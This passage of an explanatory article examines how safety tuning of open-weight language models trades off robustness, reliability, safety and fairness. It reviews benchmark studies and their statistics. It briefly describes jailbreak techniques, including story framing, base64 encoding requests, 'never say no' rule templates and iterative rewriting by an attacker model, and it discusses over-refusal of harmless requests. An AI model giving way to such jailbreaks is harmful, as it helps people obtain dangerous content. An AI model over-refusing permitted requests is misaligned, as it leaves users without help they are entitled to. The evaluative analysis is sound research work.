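# Robustness, reliability, safety and fairness in language models, and how safety tuning of open-weight models trades them off

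## What do robustness, reliability, safety and fairness mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers train these networks further to work as assistants that answer questions, write code and give advice. Trustworthiness covers the properties that make a model fit to rely on, including robustness, reliability, safety and fairness. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may refuse nearly every dangerous request but still get ordinary facts wrong, or answer well on average but poorly for people who write in a minority dialect. Many researchers suspect that safety tuning, the part of training that aims to reduce harmful output, weakens the other three properties. Testing this requires a separate definition of each property.

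Suppose someone asks an assistant how to clear a blocked kitchen sink.

Reliability is how often the model gives a correct, useful answer to an ordinary request, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a user asks how to unblock a sink, an assistant that recommends pouring cooking oil down the drain, and adds that this always works, is both wrong and overconfident. An assistant that declines to answer because drain cleaners are dangerous is also unreliable, because it gives the user no help. Declining a harmless request like this one is called over-refusal.

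Safety is how rarely the model produces harmful content or gives harmful help. For example, an assistant asked how to clear a drain might recommend bleach followed by an acidic cleaner. This may well clear the drain, but the two products together give off chlorine gas. Most safety tests use less subtle cases, in which the request itself is harmful, and measure how often the model complies (harmful compliance).

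Robustness is how little a model's behaviour changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, or when someone tries to mislead it. An assistant that gives sound advice on "How do I clear a blocked sink?" may give bad advice on "sink blokced what do i do". A model that refuses a direct request for instructions to make a toxic gas may supply them when the user puts the request in a story about a chemistry teacher. Such a request is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model break its safety rules.

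Fairness is how equally the model treats groups of people, both as users and as subjects of its answers. A model treats users unfairly if it gives four working steps for fixing a sink to someone who writes in Standard American English, but suggests calling a plumber when someone asks the same question in African American English. It treats the subjects of its answers unfairly if it assumes that whoever fixes the sink is a man.

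### From base model to safety-tuned assistant

An assistant is trained in a sequence of stages, and safety examples are a small part of the training data. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for two model sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

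The team first pretrained the network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. They then continued training on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no dedicated training as an assistant. However, the team deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the middle stage, so the distinction between this base model and an assistant is not sharp.

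Everything after that is post-training, which begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In this step, the network trains on example requests paired with answers. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, trained on about 2.27 million of these examples.

The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the assistant to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and adjusts the network directly, so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO on 200,000 prompts for the Think models.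 For every prompt, including the safety prompts, they treated the answer from the stronger of two models as the better one. The stronger model was a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and the weaker was a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one by comparing a mathematical answer with a reference or running code against test cases. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. In open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, another language model (an LLM judge) scores it.

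Safety tuning is part of these stages rather than a separate one. Three collections of safety prompts supplied 89,642 of the 2.27 million instruction examples, about 4%, and 11,881 of the 200,000 preference prompts, about 6%. The list of reinforcement-learning data contains no safety collection, yet the safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Think model rose most in that stage. It was 64.8 after instruction tuning, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and it reached 83.6 when the team ran reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps on the same data. The score of the Instruct version of the same size, which answers without a reasoning trace, fell slightly, from 92.1 after instruction tuning to 89.5 at the end.

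Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the effect of all post-training. Any difference in accuracy or fairness may therefore come from the safety examples or from the other 95% of the data.

The order of stages also differs between developers. Apertus 1.5 8B, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, went through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to the knowledge inside a model.

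### What an open-weight release contains

An open-weight model has weights (trained parameters) that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. Many releases include only the weights of the finished assistant. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, has no released base model, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't compare the assistant with the model it was trained from.

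A release is called "fully open" only if it includes the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Olmo and Apertus meet this definition. *Represented but misread* studies three base models from these two families because checkpoints are available after each post-training stage, making it possible to follow a change from one stage to the next. For Qwen3 8B, the paper compares two checkpoints, one from before post-training and one from after.

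People often use "open-source" to mean only open-weight. In *OpenEthics*, Çetin, Özen and colleagues (2025) evaluated 29 models that they call open-source. These include Olmo as well as models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, whose developers publish the weights but not the training data.

### Two kinds of score, two kinds of comparison

A tester can score a single answer for reliability or safety, but measuring robustness or fairness requires comparing such scores across answers.

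Write x for a request. Let a(x) = 1 if the model's answer to x is correct and useful, and 0 if it is not. Let h(x) = 1 if the answer is harmful, and 0 if it is not. Averages over a test set give

- A, the average of a(x) over ordinary requests: the model's accuracy.
- H, the average of h(x) over the requests in a safety test: the rate of harmful answers.

Now let m stand for either score, a or h. Take two wordings of the same request, x and x′, and two groups of people, 1 and 2. Then

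- F(m) is the share of requests for which m(x) differs from m(x′): how often rewording flips the score.
- G(m) = |M₁ − M₂|, where M₁ and M₂ are the averages of m in group 1 and group 2: the gap between groups.

Since m can be either score, there are two kinds of robustness and two kinds of fairness. For robustness, F(a) is the rate at which a typing error turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. When the second wording is a jailbreak, F(h) is the rate at which the attack changes whether the answer is harmful. A report that a model is "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which score stayed the same. For fairness, G(a) covers the two users with the blocked sink, and G(h) covers a model that writes abuse about one religion more readily than about another.

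Published benchmarks follow this pattern. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large evaluation project from Stanford known as HELM, measured robustness by altering test questions, for example with misspellings or changed capitals, and recording the model's worst result across the versions. It measured fairness by rewriting questions, for example from Standard American English into African American English, and by splitting the test set by group where the data had group labels. Both measures are based on accuracy. Çetin and colleagues went further and scored robustness separately for safety, reliability and fairness. They combined 12 safety prompts, 12 reliability prompts and 13 fairness prompts with each of 36 jailbreak templates, which produced 1,332 test items. One of the simplest templates leaves a question about identity theft unchanged and adds a request to encode the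 answer in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

Reliability has a second component, calibration, which compares stated confidence with results. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 70% chance of being toxic, about 700 of them should turn out to be toxic; the example is from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The usual measure sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes

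E = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Zero is perfect. Calibration is separate from accuracy: a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has E = 0.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model before and after tuning it for safety. The test's ordinary requests come in equal numbers from two groups of users. The numbers below are invented.

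| Measure (invented figures) | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, H | 20% | 2% |
| Accuracy, group 1 | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy, group 2 | 80% | 66% |
| Average accuracy, A | 80% | 72% |
| Gap between groups, G(a) | 0 points | 12 points |
| Answers that flip between right and wrong on rewording, F(a) | 4% | 10% |

The model does much better on the safety test, with nine in ten harmful answers gone. Average accuracy has dropped by 8 points, which a developer might accept. But accuracy has dropped by 14 points for group 2 and only 2 points for group 1, and neither the safety score nor the average shows this difference.

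The problem is usually harder to spot than in this example, where the groups are equal in size. If group 2 supplied only a tenth of the requests, average accuracy after tuning would be 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 66 = 76.8%, a drop of only 3.2 points, while the gap between the groups would still be 12 points. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* likewise cautions that its own average accuracy figures can be high even when accuracy for a small group is low.

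The flip rate also needs careful interpretation, because other measures of robustness can miss the changes it picks up. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), divides accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. Suppose that half the flips in the invented example turn right answers wrong and the other half turn wrong answers right. Accuracy is then the same on the paraphrases as on the originals, so the ratio is 1 both before and after tuning. A worst-case measure of the kind HELM uses, which counts an answer as right only if the model is right on both wordings, falls 11 points, from 78% to 67%, which is more than plain accuracy falls. Two testers using these different measures could therefore disagree about whether the model had become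 less robust.

H also has a weakness, because it counts all harmful answers equally. Rabanser and colleagues instead multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. If 18 of the invented model's original 20 percentage points of harm were low severity and 2 were high, and tuning removed only the low-severity harm, H would fall by 90%. Expected harm would fall by only about 69%, from 0.065 to 0.02, because all the high-severity answers would remain. They keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still get a good average score.

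Tuning taken to its limit produces a model that refuses everything. It gives no harmful answers, so H = 0. Rewording a prompt never changes its response, so F(a) = F(h) = 0. It treats every group identically, so both gaps are 0. If it also reports zero confidence in its answers, it is perfectly calibrated. However, it never helps anyone, so A = 0.

The case is extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary models. Any score that never varies has a flip rate and a gap of zero, however bad the score is. A developer could close the 12-point gap in the invented example by making the model worse for group 1. Robustness and fairness figures therefore mean little without the levels they compare, A and H. For the same reason, safety figures need to be reported with accuracy.

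### Where the division comes from

The refuse-everything model shows that safety and reliability are different properties, a distinction safety engineers recognized long before there were chatbots. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on accidents in software-controlled systems for decades, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system which never fails can still be unsafe. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal, as engineers knew they would. The software read the signal as a touchdown, as its specification told it to, and shut off the engines. The lander crashed although every part had met its requirements. Conversely, operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable in the strict sense, but ignoring it sometimes prevents an accident.

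Leveson explains the conflict by separating a system's mission from the constraints on how it pursues that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and it must do so without poisoning people nearby. When safety is only a constraint, the surest way to satisfy it is not to run the plant. An assistant's mission is to help, under the constraint that it does no harm. Refusing every request would satisfy that constraint in the same way, but the assistant would fail its mission.

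In a column for Communications of the ACM, she also argues that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because harm depends on the whole system around it. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall. By that standard, h(x) is at best a rough proxy for harm, because it labels text as harmful without accounting for who will read it. A paragraph on why bleach and acid make chlorine could warn one reader and show another how to make the gas. Testers score the text anyway because it is what they have, so a low H is better read as a sign that the model seldom writes things that look harmful than as a measure of injuries in the world.

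The usual starting point for language models is *Trustworthy LLMs*, a 2023 survey by Liu, Yao and colleagues. It divides trustworthiness into seven categories: robustness, reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, the ability to reason and explain, and respect for social norms. It splits these into 29 sub-categories and measures eight of them. Its definition of reliability, quoted in *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), is "generating correct, truthful and consistent output with proper confidence", which includes calibration. The survey also found that more heavily aligned models, meaning those trained more to follow human intentions, tended to do better overall, though the improvement varied by category. Çetin and colleagues adapted this taxonomy into the four-way division of robustness, reliability, safety and fairness.

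Government bodies use broader categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that it is now revising. Three of them are "valid and reliable", "safe" and "fair with harmful bias managed"; the other four cover security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, and privacy. NIST places robustness, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the basis for the other characteristics. It says that trade-offs are usual and that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but leaves the resolution of such conflicts to the values at stake in each use. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) includes a comparison showing that the European Commission's expert group puts technical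 robustness and safety under one heading, while the OECD groups robustness, security and safety together.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify individual failures. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) group them by circumstance in *aiXamine*, a platform with 46 tests that they ran on more than 120 models. They put failures in normal use under "Safety & Reliability" and failures under attack or on unfamiliar input under "Security & Robustness", and they combine privacy and fairness under a third heading. The table compares their categories with the other two schemes. The sub-categories for the first column come from MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), a summary of the 2023 survey.

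| Failure | Liu and colleagues | Çetin and colleagues | Deniz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (hallucination) | Reliability | Reliability | Safety & Reliability |
| Jailbreaks | Robustness | Robustness | Security & Robustness |
| Hate speech | Social norms, as toxicity | Fairness | Safety & Reliability |
| Stereotypes about groups | Fairness | Fairness | Privacy & Fairness |
| Over-refusal | No category | No category; refusals counted separately | Safety & Reliability |

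Hate speech is the hardest of these to classify. Çetin and colleagues put it under fairness, together with harassment and self-harm, because such content can hurt some communities more than others. This is true of hate speech but less convincing for self-harm. In the notation above, any hateful answer is harmful and raises H. Hateful answers become a fairness problem, and raise G(h), when the model produces them about some groups more than others. Because Çetin and colleagues' classification makes abusive requests part of the fairness test, a model that has learned to refuse such requests will earn a high "fairness" score whether or not it serves different users equally well.

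Over-refusal raises a similar difficulty in Deniz and colleagues' scheme, which groups it with safety alignment, the tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. If tuning makes a model refuse more of everything, one score rises and the other falls, and their average may hardly change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses different categories again, with truthfulness in place of reliability, and treats the safety tax (the accuracy or usefulness a model loses through safety tuning) as a topic within safety.

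*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines robustness as performing reliably and safely despite varied inputs or attacks, and concludes that a model open to manipulation cannot count as safe or reliable. This is reasonable, but it can mislead a reader comparing papers because it combines H and F(h) into one judgment. A model that rarely gives harmful answers to plain requests but often does under attack has a specific fault, which needs a different remedy from that of a model that answers harmful requests without any trickery.

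In the other usage, that of Rabanser and colleagues, reliability is the umbrella term for consistency between runs, robustness, predictability and safety. They deliberately leave out accuracy. An agent that fails the same tasks every time, and reports low confidence when it does, can be highly reliable in their sense, even though it would score badly on the half of this section's opening definition that concerns correct answers. Their finding that two years of more capable models brought only small improvements in reliability is therefore about how consistently agents behave and how well their confidence predicts their failures. Accuracy rose over the same period.

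## Do models that score well on one property score well on the others?

Researchers can test this by scoring many models on every property and checking whether the same models come out ahead each time. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient r. If the models score x₁, x₂, … on one property and y₁, y₂, … on another, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls steadily as the other rises.

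Two studies cover enough models and properties to help answer this question. Çetin and colleagues compared 29 open-weight models, and Deniz and colleagues compared 121 open-weight and proprietary models. On English tests, a model's safety score barely predicted its reliability score in either study. Some other pairs of scores correlate strongly, and general ability probably explains much of that.

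### Twenty-nine open-weight models in two languages

Çetin and colleagues gave each model 1,790 prompts in English and the same prompts in Turkish, with native speakers correcting the machine translations. Of the 1,790 prompts, 174 test safety, 149 test fairness and 135 test reliability. The other 1,332 are jailbreak variants of 37 of these prompts. The LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked each answer as a pass or fail against written criteria. The table gives the average share of answers that passed.

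| Property | English | English, with jailbreaks | Turkish | Turkish, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 91.5% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| Fairness | 96.8% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| Reliability | 49.5% | 45.6% | 35.1% | 29.7% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores don't support the paper's conclusion that developers seem to have put safety and fairness ahead of reliability. Most of the reliability prompts are designed to mislead, using popular myths, misattributed quotations and questions about people or papers that do not exist. The safety prompts tend to be blunt, like "How do I steal someone's identity?" A model could fail half the misleading prompts and still answer ordinary questions well, so 49.5% is not an estimate of A, the accuracy on ordinary requests defined earlier. The set doesn't test calibration either.

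The judge also marked which answers were direct refusals. These are the English results:

| Outcome | Safety | Fairness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, by refusing | 68.77% | 17.95% | 1.37% |
| Passed, without refusing | 25.51% | 78.84% | 48.12% |
| Failed, despite refusing | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.66% |
| Failed, without refusing | 5.66% | 3.18% | 49.86% |

Nearly three quarters of the passes on the safety test were refusals. On the reliability test, the models refused only 2% of the time, and half of all their answers were failed attempts. Refusing would often have scored better, since the judge passed about two thirds of the few refusals but only about half of the attempts. Passing a refusal makes sense when the question is about a book that doesn't exist, but it is another reason not to read the score as a measure of everyday usefulness.

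Çetin and colleagues do not correlate the three properties with one another. Their scores for individual models (without jailbreaks) give the following values.

| Pair of properties | r in English | r in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and fairness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fairness and reliability | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Safety and reliability | 0.18 | 0.86 |

Even the 0.18 drops to about 0.05 without DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has by far the lowest safety score. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest reliability score in English, at 63.1%, but ranks 22nd of 29 on safety. Qwen 2.5 1.5B passed 98.9% of the safety prompts but 34.9% of the reliability prompts.

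Part of the reason is that the English safety test is too easy to separate the models. Twenty-one of the 29 score above 95%, so much of the ranking depends on small differences that may be noise. In Turkish, safety scores range from 44.1% to 98.3% and the three properties are positively correlated, probably because some of the models know Turkish well and others hardly know it. Olmo 2 7B passed 99.5% of the safety prompts in English but 49.1% in Turkish, and its reliability fell from 47.4% to 10.2%. Gemma 2 27B, which performs much better in Turkish, lost only about a point on safety.

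These figures also contradict the paper's claim that ethical evaluation is "language-independent". The paper bases this claim on the averages being similar in the two languages, but they differ by 12 to 14 points, and some models' safety scores are half as high in one language as in the other. The paper is also inconsistent about refusals. Its discussion of broader impact says models refuse more in Turkish, but its results show them refusing 68.8% of safety prompts in English and 26.6% in Turkish.

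The paper also claims that larger models do better. It gives average English safety scores of 96.9% for models above 10 billion parameters and 96.3% for smaller ones. Both figures are higher than the overall average of 94.3% because they leave out four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. All four have more than 10 billion parameters, and they average 79.9%. With them included, the larger models average about 92.9%, which is below the smaller ones. Larger models still score higher on English reliability with the reasoning models included, averaging about 53.5% compared with 43.7% for smaller models.

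The robustness result is the weakest of the four. Çetin and colleagues judge most models resistant to simple attacks because jailbreak templates lowered the average English safety score by only about 3 points. But an attacker can choose the most effective template, a short list of rules telling the model never to say no, which cut average safety to 52.9% in English and 34.8% in Turkish. The comparison is also uneven, since the plain safety score covers 174 prompts and the jailbreak score covers variants of only 12. This may be why jailbreaks appear to make models slightly safer in Turkish, though the models also refused Turkish requests more often when a template surrounded them.

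Safety scores can fall sharply under stronger attacks. Deniz and colleagues tested one in which a second language model keeps rewriting the harmful request until it works. Microsoft's Phi-4, which stayed safe in 98.1% of the English template tests, scored 10 out of 100 against this attack. Llama 3.3 70B, which stayed safe in 91.4% of those tests, scored 2.

Google makes both Gemini, the judge, and the Gemma models, and Gemma 2 models took the top two places overall. Çetin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour related models. Any such bias is not uniform, because the three Gemma 3 models placed 18th, 20th and 23rd in English.

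### Nine scores for 121 models

Deniz and colleagues combined 46 tests into nine scores from 0 to 100, with higher always better. All the tests are in English.

| Score | What a model must do to score well |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Answer factual questions correctly and stay faithful to a supplied text |
| Code security | Write code without known kinds of vulnerability |
| Safety alignment | Refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic text |
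| Over-refusal | Answer harmless requests, including ones that look dangerous |
| Adversarial robustness | Classify sentences correctly after someone has altered them to mislead |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Recognise the sentiment of a text in an unusual style, such as biblical English, or with typing errors |
| Jailbreak robustness | Refuse harmful requests that come in disguise |
| Privacy | Withhold personal data and judge when sharing it is appropriate |
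| Fairness | Avoid stereotypes, gendered wording and taking sides between ideologies |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B judged every test that had no judge of its own, and it is also one of the models tested, ranking sixth. The team rescored everything with Gemma 3 27B, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.985, so a large general error by one judge is unlikely. The correlation doesn't rule out favouritism, because several extra points for one model out of 121 would barely change it.

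The highest correlation Deniz and colleagues quote is 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83), between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness. Both scores come from classifying altered sentences, so a correlation is to be expected. The correlation of 0.73 (0.62 to 0.81) between hallucination and code security is more surprising, because recalling facts and avoiding insecure code are different tasks. They also found that models with higher safety and jailbreak scores tend to refuse more harmless requests, which a later section covers.

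The paper's closest measures of safety and reliability are its safety alignment and hallucination scores. It lists all nine scores for 42 of the models, and the correlation between these two is about 0.16 across those models. Without one model, a Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the correlation falls almost to zero. The two studies used different tests and judges, but the relation is weak and nearly the same in both, and in both it depends on a single distilled model.

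Fairness looks quite different in the two studies. Across the same 42 models, it has these approximate correlations with other scores:

| Fairness and … | r |
|---|---|
| Code security | 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.73 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.42 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 0.38 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 0.24 |
| Safety alignment | 0.10 |
| Privacy | −0.02 |

Fairness is nearly unrelated to safety here, whereas the scores from Çetin and colleagues gave a correlation of 0.71 between the two in English. This is most likely because the two teams define fairness differently. A model that refuses abusive requests does well on both Çetin's fairness test and the safety test. One of the four fairness tests that Deniz and colleagues use is a reading-comprehension exercise in which stereotypes suggest the wrong answer, so a model needs some skill to do well on it, whatever its safety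 tuning. Another has the model predict people's incomes and checks whether its errors follow race or sex.

Refusal also affects the fairness score in this version, because a quarter of that score comes from a test of whether the model declines to favour an ideology or a lifestyle. In one of that test's two categories, Gemma 4 31B scored 92 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1. This test accounts for most of the 20-point gap between the two models' fairness scores. They were much closer on the stereotype questions, at 95 and 87.

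Privacy scores correlate only weakly with the other eight scores. The average correlation, ignoring sign, is 0.13, and six of the eight are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with safety alignment is higher, at 0.38. Deniz and colleagues infer that ordinary safety tuning does not address privacy. That may be right, but the privacy score also combines very different abilities. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88 on declining to disclose personal details, but 4 and 0 on two versions of a test that tries to extract email addresses from a well-known collection of company emails. An average of tests with such different results could correlate weakly with every other score even if each test correlated strongly with some of them.

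### General ability as a common cause

Two properties can correlate because a third factor raises both. For language models, the obvious candidate is general capability, meaning how well a model understands text, recalls facts and follows instructions. The Qwen 3.5 models make its effect fairly easy to isolate because, according to Deniz and colleagues, they share an architecture and post-training and differ only in size.

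| Score | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 32.0 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| Code security | 54.7 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| Fairness | 41.7 | 59.3 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 52.2 | 65.1 | 69.8 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 66.4 | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 54.5 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Safety alignment | 94.8 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Privacy | 65.9 | 51.0 | 48.4 |

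Six of these scores rise together as models get larger, without the need for separate tuning for fairness or secure code. Most of the gain comes before 4 billion parameters, so any set of models that includes very small ones will show strong correlations among these six scores. Safety alignment and privacy scores fall as models get larger, which fits their weak correlations with the rest.

A little algebra shows how far a common cause can go. Suppose that two scores each correlate with capability at c₁ and c₂, and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at c₁c₂. If hallucination and code security each correlated with capability at 0.85 (an invented figure), the expected correlation between them would be 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, almost exactly the 0.73 that the study found. The standard correction, which removes the part of a correlation that a third variable explains,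 is

r₁₂.c = (r₁₂ − c₁c₂) / √((1 − c₁²)(1 − c₂²)).

With these numbers, the result is about 0.03. Checking whether the true figures are near 0.85 requires a separate measure of capability for every model.

*Safetywashing* (2024) measures how dozens of safety benchmarks correlate with capability and training compute across common chat models, and finds that many correlate highly with capability. A developer can report better "safety" results on such a benchmark simply by training a stronger model, which is the practice the title refers to. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have no correlation with capability.

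Robustness scores are especially prone to this problem because of how testers compute them. The adversarial and out-of-distribution scores from Deniz and colleagues are accuracy on altered inputs, so in the earlier notation they measure A on a harder test set, not the flip rate F(a). Suppose altering the sentences lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and leaves another's at 70%. The first model gets the higher robustness score, although only its accuracy fell.

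Differences in capability could also explain the Turkish results. The 29 models vary so much in how well they handle Turkish that this ability largely determines every score. All of them are at least competent in English, so more specific differences, such as how a developer trained the model to refuse, can have more effect on the scores.

### From differences between models to the effects of tuning

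None of these correlations can settle whether safety tuning harms the other properties. That question concerns what happens to *one* model when its developer tunes it, while a correlation across models compares different models from different developers, with different sizes and training data. The two can even have opposite signs. Take three invented models:

| Invented model | Safety before tuning | Safety after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
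|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 65% | 61% |
| Large | 70% | 90% | 80% | 76% |

Testing only the three finished models would show a perfect correlation between safety and accuracy (r = 1), even though tuning lowered each model's accuracy by 4 points. Conversely, if the most safety-minded developers happened to release smaller models, safety and accuracy would correlate negatively even if tuning didn't lower accuracy.

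Deniz and colleagues mix up the two readings when they say their negative correlations show that models get worse at answering harmless requests as they improve at refusing harmful ones. Their data on this point compare different models and do not track any model as it improves. Comparisons between models built on the same base are better evidence, and the paper makes a few, including a distillation experiment covered in a later section.

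The confidence intervals are too narrow, perhaps by a good deal, because many of the models are closely related. The intervals are about as wide as one would expect from roughly a hundred unrelated models. But the five Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion parameters or more, for example, all score between 98 and 100 on jailbreak robustness and between 48 and 55 on privacy. They count as five observations, although their scores mostly reflect one developer's choices.

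### The trouble with a single trust score

Both studies average each model's scores and rank the models by the result. Deniz and colleagues weight the nine scores equally. Their top model, with 81.8, is labeled GPT-5 but is actually GPT-5 mini, and their "Claude-4.5" is the small Haiku model. These are inexpensive versions of models that their developers have since replaced, so the ranking doesn't show which systems are best in late 2026, though it is still useful for studying how rankings behave.

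When scores are weighted equally, those that vary more between models have more influence on the average. Among the top 20 models, jailbreak robustness ranges from 47.4 to 99.5 and out-of-distribution robustness only from 82.4 to 91.6, so jailbreak robustness can change a model's average nearly six times as much. Similarly, most models in the overall ranking by Çetin and colleagues score near 100% on safety and fairness, and much of the difference in their ranks comes from the reliability questions.

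To see how much the choice of weights matters, Deniz and colleagues reranked their top 15 models under six sets of weights, each meant to suit a different use. A model's weighted score under each set is S = w₁s₁ + … + w₉s₉, where s₁ to s₉ are its nine scores and the weights add up to 1. For example, the healthcare weights are larger for hallucination, privacy and safety, and the code-assistant weights are larger for code security and resistance to attacks. The table shows the rank of five models under each set.

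| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

GPT-4o has the best privacy score in the study, 91.1, but a poor jailbreak score of 51.4, so it ranks first under the weights for research and fourteenth under the weights for a code assistant. Four different models rank first under at least one set of weights. On average, switching from one set to another reverses the order of 27% of the pairs of models, or about 28 of the 105 pairs. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here it is 0.455, where 1 would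 mean identical rankings.

The team chose the six sets of weights by hand, so it also drew 10,000 sets at random. Across all the models, the rankings from random weights agreed fairly well with the equal-weight ranking, with an average τ of 0.775. One of the four leading models ranked first in 82% of the draws, but eight different models ranked first at least once. An overall score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the strong ones.

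Any weighted average lets a high score in one area make up for a low one elsewhere, so better weights would not solve the whole problem. Someone running a medical chatbot may not accept that excellent jailbreak resistance makes up for leaking patient data. The alternative is to set a minimum for each score. If a buyer required at least 70 on all nine, only one of the 42 models with complete scores, Gemma 4 26B, would qualify. It ranks fifth under equal weights and first under none of the six sets of weights. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Gemma 4 31B misses it by 0.4 points on privacy. A sensible buyer would also set different minimums for different scores, since 70 is mediocre for safety alignment but good for adversarial robustness.

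QCRI's *LLM Evals For Safety, Security, and Privacy*, an undated project page from the Qatari institute where Deniz and colleagues work, accepts this point and calls for separate weights and minimum scores for each use. It also warns that even "safety" covers several behaviours, and that treating them as one can give misleading scores and rankings. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model scores at least 98.8 on seven of the nine tests behind its safety alignment score, but 42 and 31 on the other two, which use moderation tools from OpenAI and Google to score its answers. Its average of 85.6 hides this gap, and the model would pass a minimum of 80 for safety alignment despite the two low scores.

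## Does safety tuning make a model less accurate?

Safety tuning can make a model less accurate, but the loss depends heavily on how the developer tunes it. In published experiments on open-weight models, the loss ranges from almost nothing to half of the model's reasoning accuracy. Each experiment tests the same model before and after tuning, so a change in score can't come from differences in size, architecture or pretraining data, as it could in a comparison of different models.

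*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the change in accuracy as ΔA = A₁ − A₀, where A₀ is a model's accuracy before safety tuning and A₁ is its accuracy afterwards. When ΔA is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues had already studied this idea in 2021 as an "alignment tax".

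A drop in accuracy after safety tuning may not be due entirely to the safety examples, because further training on almost anything can disturb skills a model already has. A stricter experiment would train a second copy of the model for just as long on examples unrelated to safety, and attribute to safety only the accuracy that the safety-tuned model loses beyond what the second copy loses. None of the experiments below does quite this, though several change one part of the training at a time.

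### An early test with general preference data

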